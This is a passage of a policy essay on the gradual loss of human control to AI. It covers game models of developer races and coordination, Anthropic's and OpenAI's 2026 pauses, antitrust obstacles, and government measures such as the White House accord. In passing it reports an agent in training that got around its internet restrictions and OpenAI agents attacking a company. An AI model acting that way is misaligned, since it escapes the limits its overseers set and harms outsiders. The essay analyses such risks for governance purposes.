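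Explaining the problem to the companies would not solve it, because they could all understand the table and still have no reason to go first. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper written with the help of AI, credits this point to the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who wrote about such dilemmas in 1980. The paper finds the same dilemma among ordinary firms. When workers become more productive, each firm does better by producing more than by shortening hours, even if all the firms would prefer shorter hours for everyone. So the AI companies' customers may face a similar dilemma, with far more firms involved.

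Companies could still keep their bans under these payoffs. Four companies with bans would gain 2 each even if the fifth refused to join. A fine of 8 for having no ban would make the ban the better choice in every row. Repetition could also help. Suppose the companies play every year and drop their bans for good as soon as one of them cheats. A cheat gains 7 in the first year and loses 5 in every later one, so cheating isn't worthwhile if a company values next year's profits at 58% or more of this year's. But this only works if the others can detect the cheating, and a company that expects to be far ahead in two years may not care what happens in the third.

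The assumption that a ban benefits the companies is also optimistic. Suppose instead that each ban is worth 1 unit to each company and 50 to the rest of society. If all five companies adopted it, each would gain 5 units and lose 10, so they would turn down even an agreement that nobody could break. Yet the rest of society would gain 250 units, while the companies together would lose only 25. The slow loss of control is probably closer to this version, because a software company loses little when redundant clerks lose their political influence. In that case, an agreement among the companies could not replace a law.

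The table assumes that every ban does the same amount of good, but under premise (4b) a lone ban does less. If rivals took over 90% of the banned business, as in the earlier example of a company leaving the market, a lone ban would be worth 0.3 units to each company instead of 3, and the company that adopted it would lose 9.7 units.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of competition between AI developers, describes a different situation, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and each can speed up by taking fewer precautions.

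- *n* is the number of teams.
- Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and a maximum called μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

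Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level, *s*, by a tiny amount, *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *dse*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *d*, so its expected loss is *d*/*n*. It stops lowering its safety level when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

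With μ set to 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk in this model. However, if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that learns it is weak has more reason to cut corners. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes few precautions if the runner-up is close behind, but can take full precautions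 if its lead is large enough.

This model only partly fits a slow, systemic risk. It has one winner and one disaster, and the danger depends entirely on the winner's precautions, so everyone would be safe if the most careful team won. In a slow loss of control, no company wins at a particular moment. Many companies sell AI models at the same time, and the danger depends on how much people use all of them. A leading company whose AI models never malfunctioned would still sell them to the bank that replaces its loan officers, and might sell more of them because they were reliable. The public-goods game fits this problem better.

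The race model is still useful, but only for explaining why a company with a narrow lead has little room for restraint that would set it back. One can check how large the leads are.

### How quickly rivals catch up

The leading AI companies are close together. Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimates that a few months often separate the top American companies and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The leader also changes. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2024, and Google and xAI have both led since.

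Open-weight models make replacement even easier, because anyone can download and run their files, and their makers can't take them back. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. This estimate is hard to reconcile with Amodei's figure, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The gap probably depends on what is measured, and a model that does well on standard tests may still work poorly for customers.

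A delay of a few months can matter a lot when a model has a dangerous ability. According to Axios, Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, reports that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and that Amodei later said this had probably used up much of its several-month lead. So a company can withhold an ability that rivals don't immediately supply, which gives software makers time to fix the flaws.

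A delay by one company does less to slow ordinary adoption. An insurer that wants to replace its claims staff needs only a model that can handle claims, and several companies may already sell one. Premise (4b) is therefore more plausible for the slow route than for the sudden dangers people usually mean by an AI race. Competitors still won't replace the company entirely, since some customers would find it expensive to switch or would distrust the alternatives, but a few loyal customers would hardly reduce the risk substantially.

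Some restrictions could also spread by example. A rival might copy a ban on using AI for welfare decisions that no one checks, to avoid looking reckless, particularly if it made little money from that use. It would be much less likely to copy a company that stopped selling its main product.

### What happened to Anthropic's pledge

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to adding costly safeguards once a model reached certain dangerous capabilities, and to pausing if it couldn't put them in place, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in the race model behaves similarly when everyone's capability is public.

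Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do. On its own, Anthropic plans to publish a safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models, with a procedure for outside review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the steps Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. At certain levels of capability, for example, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that its model adds little to the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to promote these steps across the industry, but does not commit to following them if nobody else does.

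One of the most safety-minded companies has published a list of what it believes safety requires, but says it may not do those things unless other companies do. This is good evidence that competition limits what a company will promise. It is weaker evidence for (4b), which is about what a promise would achieve, because a company that wants to keep selling has a strong incentive to conclude that stopping would be pointless.

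According to GovAI, another justification for the change, besides competition, was that the old policy rewarded the company for not noticing danger. If admitting that a model had reached a threshold could lead to a pause, staff had an incentive not to admit it. A pledge can fail in this way even at a company with no rivals.

In June, Anthropic argued more directly against pausing alone. It said a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that the world needs (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

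### The pauses of 2026

Even so, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work that year without waiting for an agreement. Axios reports that Altman called the Hugging Face hack in July the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In August, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, it paused training of its most capable models again after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions.

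Anthropic went further in November. It postponed the start of training for its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to align the model better and protect its files from theft. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Eadicicco (2026) adds in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

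Tech Trenches doubts that the delay is significant. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts, and the company decides for itself when it is ready. The company also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway. Still, the newsletter accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its filings for the share sale, where a false statement can have legal consequences.

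The delay counts against a strong reading of (4b), on which competition leaves a company no choice. Six weeks is a serious setback when rivals are a few months behind. But a company may be able to delay without reducing the risk, and nobody yet knows whether OpenAI or Google will use the six weeks to move ahead.

Anthropic's plans also show roughly how what a company will do alone differs from what it would accept if its competitors had to do the same. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. It wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, which is four to six times as long. Competition may not fully explain the difference, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a company may reasonably start small.

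OpenAI's pauses are poor evidence that companies would respond to a slow loss of control, because the pauses followed visible events. OpenAI's agents had attacked a particular company in a particular week, engineers could trace the attack to OpenAI's own systems, and managers could decide when they had dealt with the cause. None of this would be true of a slow loss of control. If an AI company learned that its customers had stopped checking the system's decisions, it would have no obvious day on which to pause and no way to tell when it could start again.

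An incident at another company may have contributed to Anthropic's November delay, although Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named two things that had convinced him of the need to slow down, the Hugging Face hack and AI's growing role in building AI. He thought every leading company should act as if the hack had happened to it. If the hack did contribute to the delay, that is encouraging for preventing accidents, but it doesn't help with a risk that produces no incidents at any company.

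The record from before the incidents is worse. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking all AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but, as Felstead points out, no company paused. However, a lot else changed between 2023 and 2026. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

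All these pauses also concerned training and new releases, so customers could keep adopting the models already on sale, as they could under the slowdown that the companies' employees had asked for.

### Could a few companies agree?

In the game, four companies could benefit by acting together, so the small number of leading developers might be an advantage, because a few companies can negotiate more easily than thousands. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks that other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, which might leave only two companies to negotiate.

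*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, tried to start such an agreement. It took its central phrase from the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that others could verify its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately because it could take that step alone.

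The other companies responded quickly, but mostly to the easy part of the plan. Altman agreed about pacing and promised to let evaluators in too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that this commits him to no particular policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a version of the plan, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). The evaluators could make later promises more credible, because players in the repeated game can keep cooperating only if they can see who cheats. But letting evaluators in costs a company far less than giving up sales.

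Some people who share Amodei's worries think that an agreement among American companies would not be enough even for the danger he has in mind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so China would probably have to agree as well. A similar limit applies to the slow route, since an agreement among American companies to restrict a use would not bind the makers of Chinese open-weight models.

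### When agreeing is illegal

American companies that agreed to slow down could also be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a promise by rivals not to develop or release products closely resembles such an agreement.

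The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models. They resume once they have found and dealt with the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, this is unlikely to be illegal, because nobody has agreed to anything. If they sign a contract, a court may condemn it outright. If each company separately hires the same auditor, the legal risk is somewhere in between. The features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, notices, checks and penalties, would also prove an illegal agreement.

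Good intentions might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. An association of engineers once argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead concedes that judges might treat AI differently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mainly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

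Companies can cooperate in other ways with less risk. They already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also discusses shared incident reports and pooled computing power for safety tests. These measures may help with models that malfunction or that criminals misuse, but they don't require any company to sell less.

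The companies could also ask the Justice Department to review a proposed collaboration and give a view on whether it is legal, as ProMarket describes. In February 2026 the department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how to treat collaborations between competitors. Felstead thinks new guidance could set out when the authorities would weigh up a pause instead of condemning it. The cleanest solution would be a law requiring companies to stop at specified levels of capability, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy, but Felstead considers this the least likely option in the near term.

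An agreement aimed at slow, systemic risks would be even harder to defend. If the leading companies agreed not to sell AI that could do clerks' work without human supervision, they couldn't point to a failed test or a dangerous ability, and the product they withheld would be one that worked. Office automation would become scarcer and probably more expensive, so the companies might recover much of their lost sales revenue through higher prices. That would make the agreement easier to keep, but competition law exists to stop companies from jointly restricting supply and raising prices.

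Critics suspect that limits on competition would serve the leading AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would suit established companies like Anthropic, because newcomers couldn't afford to comply. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that racing for customers and investors is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He notes that Amodei was asking for a slowdown while Anthropic was ahead.

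Amodei's motives matter less than these critics suggest, because a rule that benefits a leading company may also protect the public, and even a sincere person may propose a rule that mainly protects the company. Still, the critics' suspicion is a practical obstacle, because the companies need the public's permission for the kind of agreement the public has most reason to distrust.

### Asking for rules and resisting them

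Companies can ask a government to change the game. In the passage that The American Conservative quotes, Amodei calls regulation of all the leading American companies the most effective method, because it covers those that won't cooperate. Such regulation would work like the fine of 8. A company that would lose 7 by acting alone would gain 5 if all five acted, so it could sincerely support a law that made them all act.

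In November, Amodei published five principles for legislation. According to Mathur, the principles would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model. Regulators could block training or release if they judged the risk unacceptable. Companies would have to let evaluators in, and the law would limit AI's role in improving itself and the overall pace of AI development.

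Anthropic's lobbying hasn't all gone in that direction. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a leaked bill that the company drafted. It would have replaced many state laws with federal rules that were stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than no bill. One critic, Nathan Calvin, said the bill set a very high bar for the federal government to block a company's systems. In a long reply, Amodei listed decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, including its support for California's transparency law and the delay of Mythos.

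Some people in the industry oppose new rules more openly. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Companies therefore have political influence, but they use some of it against each other. The game partly explains this, because a company that thinks it can win the race has less reason to want a law that slows everyone.

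Even the companies that want rules mostly want them for dangers other than slow, systemic ones. In his first essay, Amodei lists serious economic disruption among the risks of AI and argues that society needs time to decide how to use AI. But his five principles are about how companies train, test and release frontier models. A law that followed them exactly would still let firms replace people with any model that regulators had approved.

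Amodei suggested to an interviewer in May 2025 that governments might take perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn each time someone uses a model, and redistribute it. Rivals couldn't undercut a company that paid this tax, because they would have to pay it too. The tax could replace some of the wages and wage taxes that automation removes. But it would also make governments depend more on AI companies for revenue, which Kulveit and colleagues list as one way citizens could lose influence over the state.

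## What governments could do, and whether they would

A government could impose the fine of 8 that would lead all five companies in the game to ban unchecked welfare decisions. It can also act far outside the AI industry, by taxing a bank that replaces its loan officers or by deciding how many human officials it employs. Claim (5) is that existing bodies can change the conditions for everyone and would do so. If any existing body can, a government probably can, but governments often leave their powers unused.

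### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated how much difference action might make. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, each rated the risks they knew about, out of a total of 24.

For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody adopts further measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

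Two of the 24 risks resemble the slow route. One is power centralisation, in which AI concentrates power and resources among those who own it or have access to it. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 18% under business as usual and 11% with mitigations. The other is inequality and unemployment, which they also put at 11% with mitigations. By contrast, their estimate for competition between developers and between states fell from about 17% to 7%. The panel apparently thought that sensible policy would reduce the risk from competition more than the risk from concentrated power. But different experts rated different risks, and each had to imagine what the mitigations were.

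None of these figures is the probability of an existential catastrophe. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and an ordinary recession can cost far more than that. The same level included "authoritarian lock-in", which might well be existential, and the results don't show which outcomes the experts had in mind. The estimates stop in 2030, while a slow loss of control could take decades. Some of the experts also volunteered through a public form, and people who volunteer to rate AI risks may worry about them more than their colleagues do.

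The panel gave both governments and developers high ratings for responsibility. But the researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for a single rating. An expert who thought governments ought to act but couldn't might have given the same rating as one who thought they could. The high ratings are therefore good evidence that experts want governments to act, but poor evidence for claim (5).

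The researchers argue that safeguards on models can't remove the risks that come from market structure and the distribution of wealth. They assign those risks to competition policy, labour protections and other institutions, not to developers' safety teams. They didn't ask which measures would work. They also warn that developers and governments could fail together. A developer under pressure to cut corners also has a reason to lobby for weaker rules.

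### Taxing and sharing the income from AI

If people lose wages to AI, a government could tax the companies that gain and give those people the money. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to give people an income and partly to subsidise human work in important sectors. People would then still have money to spend, so businesses would still have a reason to make what people want.

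The payments might have to be very large. Suppose the invented country taxes wages at 30%, so its 60 units of wage tax come from 200 units of wages, and workers take home 140. If firms replace 10% of the remaining human work each year, then after ten years wages have fallen to 70 units and workers take home 49. To make up the difference, the government would have to pay households 91 units a year, and it would also have to replace 39 units of lost wage tax. The total is 130 units, the same amount that firms have saved in wages.

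If the economy hadn't grown, firms would then gain nothing from automation and would lose whatever they spent on the AI. Growth could make the payments affordable, and Kulveit and colleagues think the economy might grow substantially while people lose influence over it. But a small tax would raise far too little to cover the payments. If firms paid AI companies half of what they saved on wages, the 3% tax Amodei suggested would raise about two units.

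Companies could weaken the tax by moving their profits to countries that don't levy it. Even a generous payment or a subsidised job would replace people's income without making anyone need them.

### Competition policy and limits on ownership

Competition authorities could weaken the link between wealth and political influence by blocking mergers or breaking up the largest AI companies. It would then be harder for any one company to outspend everyone else on lobbying and advertising.

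Competition policy is most useful if the danger is that a few owners end up ruling everybody else, but breaking up companies could make things worse if the danger is that nobody ends up in control. A hundred small companies can replace workers as readily as one large one, and each would be less able to hold back. In Critch's story, people are driven out of the economy by automated companies that compete fiercely and charge low prices.

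A government could also forbid AI systems from owning assets, or limit their role in markets, as Kulveit and colleagues propose. As long as every company and bank account belongs to a person, someone has the legal right to tell the AI system managing it to stop. But ownership on paper is easy to arrange. Someone could own a trading firm, sign its accounts once a year and have no idea what its systems buy, and the public register would look the same as if the owner made every decision.

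### Keeping people in government

The law could require that a person decide welfare claims, court cases and arrests. Rulers would then still depend on officials and police officers who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence does a lot to protect citizens.

Such a law could fail because people who have to approve too many decisions stop checking them. An official who signs off 2,000 claims in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. The law would have to limit the number of cases per official, which would mean paying for more officials.

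Keeping people in public safety and court jobs might not cost much. Governments in the EU spend a little under 2% of GDP on police, courts, prisons and fire services. Even if AI could do all of that work for nothing, a country that kept people in those jobs would give up less than 2% of its income. A limit on automation throughout the economy could be far more expensive. If it held growth to 2% a year while a rival country of the same size grew by 5%, the rival's economy would be about 1.8 times as large after 20 years.

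Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the harder people will try to get round it. By that reasoning, a rule that limits AI only in courts and policing should last longer than most, since it sacrifices relatively little. But a leader who wants a police force that never refuses orders has no reason to pass a law ensuring that police can refuse them.

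Kulveit and colleagues also want governments to strengthen people's influence directly. They suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, requirements that AI-written laws remain understandable, and AI "delegates" that would argue for a person's interests as quickly as the AI systems on the other side. They doubt that more voting would be enough. If AI systems came to shape most of what voters believed, a direct democracy would be more exposed to that influence than a parliament.

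### Measuring, slowing down and making agreements

Governments can compel firms to report things that researchers can only guess at. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure AI's share of GDP and of corporate decisions, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, their role in policing and in drafting policy, and how complex new laws are, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

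Measurement wouldn't save jobs, but it could help people notice a change whose individual steps are too small to alarm anyone. It would become less reliable once the government attached penalties to the results, because a firm could report fewer automated decisions by having a manager click "approve" on each one. Nobody knows where the danger begins, either, and Kulveit and colleagues list the search for tipping points among the unsolved research problems. A minister who learned that AI made 40% of major corporate decisions therefore couldn't tell whether that was too much.

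Governments could use taxes or licences to slow the adoption of AI. This would give people time to work out a response, and would affect the slow route more directly than slowing AI development would. If firms in the invented country replaced 5% of the remaining human work each year instead of 10%, workers would still supply about 36 of their original 60 units of tax after ten years, rather than 21. Workers would still lose influence, but they would have more of it while they decided what to do.

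All of these measures would be easier to keep if other countries adopted them too. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. An international agreement could remove some of this competitive pressure, but it would have to cover things that foreign inspectors can't easily check. Inspectors might be able to count the chips in a data centre, but they would have to watch another country's judges at work to find out whether the judges write their own judgments.

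### What existed in December 2026

The European Union has some of the strongest formal powers over AI companies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order its developer to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict the model or take it off the European market. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

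These powers depend on the legal definition of systemic risk, so the Commission would struggle to use them against the ordinary adoption of average models. Another part of the Act, which comes closer to addressing the slow route, will require that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems, including some that assess claims for public benefits or help judges apply the law. Those duties did not yet apply in December 2026, and they would still let a ministry replace fifty officials with one overseer.

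The United States has mostly relied on promises. It moved towards controls after Anthropic revealed how good Claude Mythos was at finding security flaws. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, 15 months after President Trump had set out to free the industry from government constraints. In June he ordered a scheme for officials to examine such models before release, but it was voluntary, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

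On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of their models, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for hacking that nobody intended
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
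- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the board to oversee the rest

The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). It also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

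After officials met the AI accord's signers on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees will "aim" to meet by that date too, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

All four layers are meant to catch models that do something dangerous or unexpected, so a company could keep every one of these promises while selling office automation to every firm in the country. The accord does refer to companies that deploy frontier models as well as those that train them, and deployers decide whether to replace people. But Crowell & Moring say it remains to be seen whether deployers will adopt the accord.

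Several American states have gone further than the federal government by passing binding laws that require developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Illinois also requires safety audits. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would turn many of the same ideas into federal law. The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). The proposal was not yet law when AGORA collected its copy in July.

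The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October, could lead to broader action. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, after consulting consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as the industry. Those groups might well raise jobs and human control, but the Force only has to write a report.

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. In the official statements reproduced by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue". Before a November trip to China, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings,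 share ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Bessent said that on that trip, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Of everything the two governments have discussed, this is the most relevant to a slow loss of control, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. But a commander who accepts every recommendation from a machine is also "involved", so the agreement's effect would depend heavily on how the word is defined, and nobody has published a definition.

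None of these measures is aimed mainly at the gradual loss of human control. The European rules on oversight and the understanding between Trump and Xi might each protect one of the ties between governments and people. The rest deal with dangerous models and sudden incidents.

### Why governments might make things worse

Governments have to respond to the slow loss of control while competing with one another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries which rely on people for defence, planning and economic growth may fall behind those that give more of this work to AI. They cite MacInnes and others, who argue in a 2024 article that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

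The military is the clearest case. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do. He worries that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. If one side decides in seconds, the other can't easily wait for a general to review the information.

Governments adopt AI for the same ordinary reasons as firms. On the day Trump signed the accord, he ordered agencies to bring federal services together on a website with an AI chatbot. The order covers services with more than 100,000 users a year, but agencies keep their authority to decide cases. A chatbot that helps people find the right form is useful and probably harmless, and so would be most of the steps that led a government to need fewer officials. AI systems that stay under control also don't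 take bribes or build their own factions, so honest reformers and dictators could both want more of them.

Competition might prevent governments from helping, but Kulveit and colleagues raise a more troubling objection, that governments might help with one part of the problem in a way that worsens another. They call this shifting the burden. People who have lost their economic power ask the state to protect them, and their safety then depends on a state that has less and less reason to listen to them.

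In the invented country, the workers lose leverage over the government and come to depend on it. At the start, the government takes 60 units a year from their wages and pays them no income. Ten years later it takes 21 and pays them 91. By then, the government would lose 21% of its original budget if the workers went on strike, and households would lose 65% of their income if the government stopped the payments.

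Governments that rely on oil money are in a similar position, but a government that relied on AI profits might need even less from its people, because it could also automate its soldiers.

The burden can also shift in other directions. If people asked the state to protect them from manipulative AI-generated media, officials would gain power over what everyone reads. If people tried to control those officials by giving voters more power, whoever shaped the voters' opinions would gain power instead. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government can't safely repair one system by relying on another that AI is also weakening, though they don't claim that such measures always backfire.

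Finally, governments may not want to act, or may not know how. The American measures of 2026 followed alarming events, and a slow loss of control might never produce such events. VOA reports that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and that AI is "almost completely good".

### Replies to the objection

The objection about competition is strong for armies and for industries that sell abroad, but weaker for courts, elections and the police, where automation gives a country little advantage over its rivals. A country could therefore automate its factories and still keep people in the parts of government that matter most to its citizens' freedom. Its army would remain a problem, since soldiers can overthrow a government as well as defend it.

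Governments have also restricted profitable technologies before, despite foreign competition. In 1839, Prussia banned children under nine from its factories and limited older children to ten hours a day, while British mills were competing for the same customers. But Prussia may have done this partly because it needed soldiers. A general had reported that factory districts could no longer supply enough healthy recruits, and his report was used to argue for the law, though historians disagree about how much it mattered. A government with an automated army would not have that reason to protect children.

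How people receive the money greatly affects their dependence on the state. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision the next year. Kulveit and colleagues describe this danger. But in 2018 Alaskans elected a new governor who had promised to restore the payment, so voters who depended on the money still had power over the government that paid it.

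A government could make the income harder to take away by giving citizens shares in AI companies as their own property. It could still confiscate the shares, but only by defeating the owners in court. This protection would work only if the courts stayed independent, which is another reason to keep people working in them. So a combination of measures may answer the shifted-burden objection better than any one of them, if a government adopts them while it still depends on its citizens.

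That makes timing important. In the invented country, workers have the most influence in the first year, when almost nothing seems wrong. The philosopher of technology David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. People can still change the course of a new technology, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is too much a part of their lives to change easily.

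There are some early signs of concern. In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and asked how many more warnings lawmakers needed. But the measures she called for, a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, would do little about ordinary adoption of AI.

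### The ozone treaty as a precedent

The Montreal Protocol is the most hopeful precedent, because it dealt with a slow danger from ordinary products that worked as intended. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe to handle and useful in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs would gradually destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Each refrigerator added very little to the damage, and the people who bought them meant no harm.

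Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. They have ended nearly all production of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

In terms of the earlier game, the treaty's designers changed the incentives by penalizing countries that stayed out and rewarding those that joined. Members could not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that refused to join lost customers and suppliers. Poorer countries had more time to comply, and from the early 1990s they also received money to help them do so.

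So states can cooperate against a harm that builds up slowly, without waiting for a war or an explosion. But they did have one shock in 1985, when British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and images of it soon appeared around the world. It is hard to think of a picture that would cause similar alarm about a gradual loss of political influence.

An agreement on AI would also lack several of the Montreal Protocol's other advantages. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Those substitutes kept food cold without destroying ozone. With AI, the benefit and the harm are much harder to separate, because a firm saves money by no longer needing the worker, and no substitute could preserve both the saving and the job.

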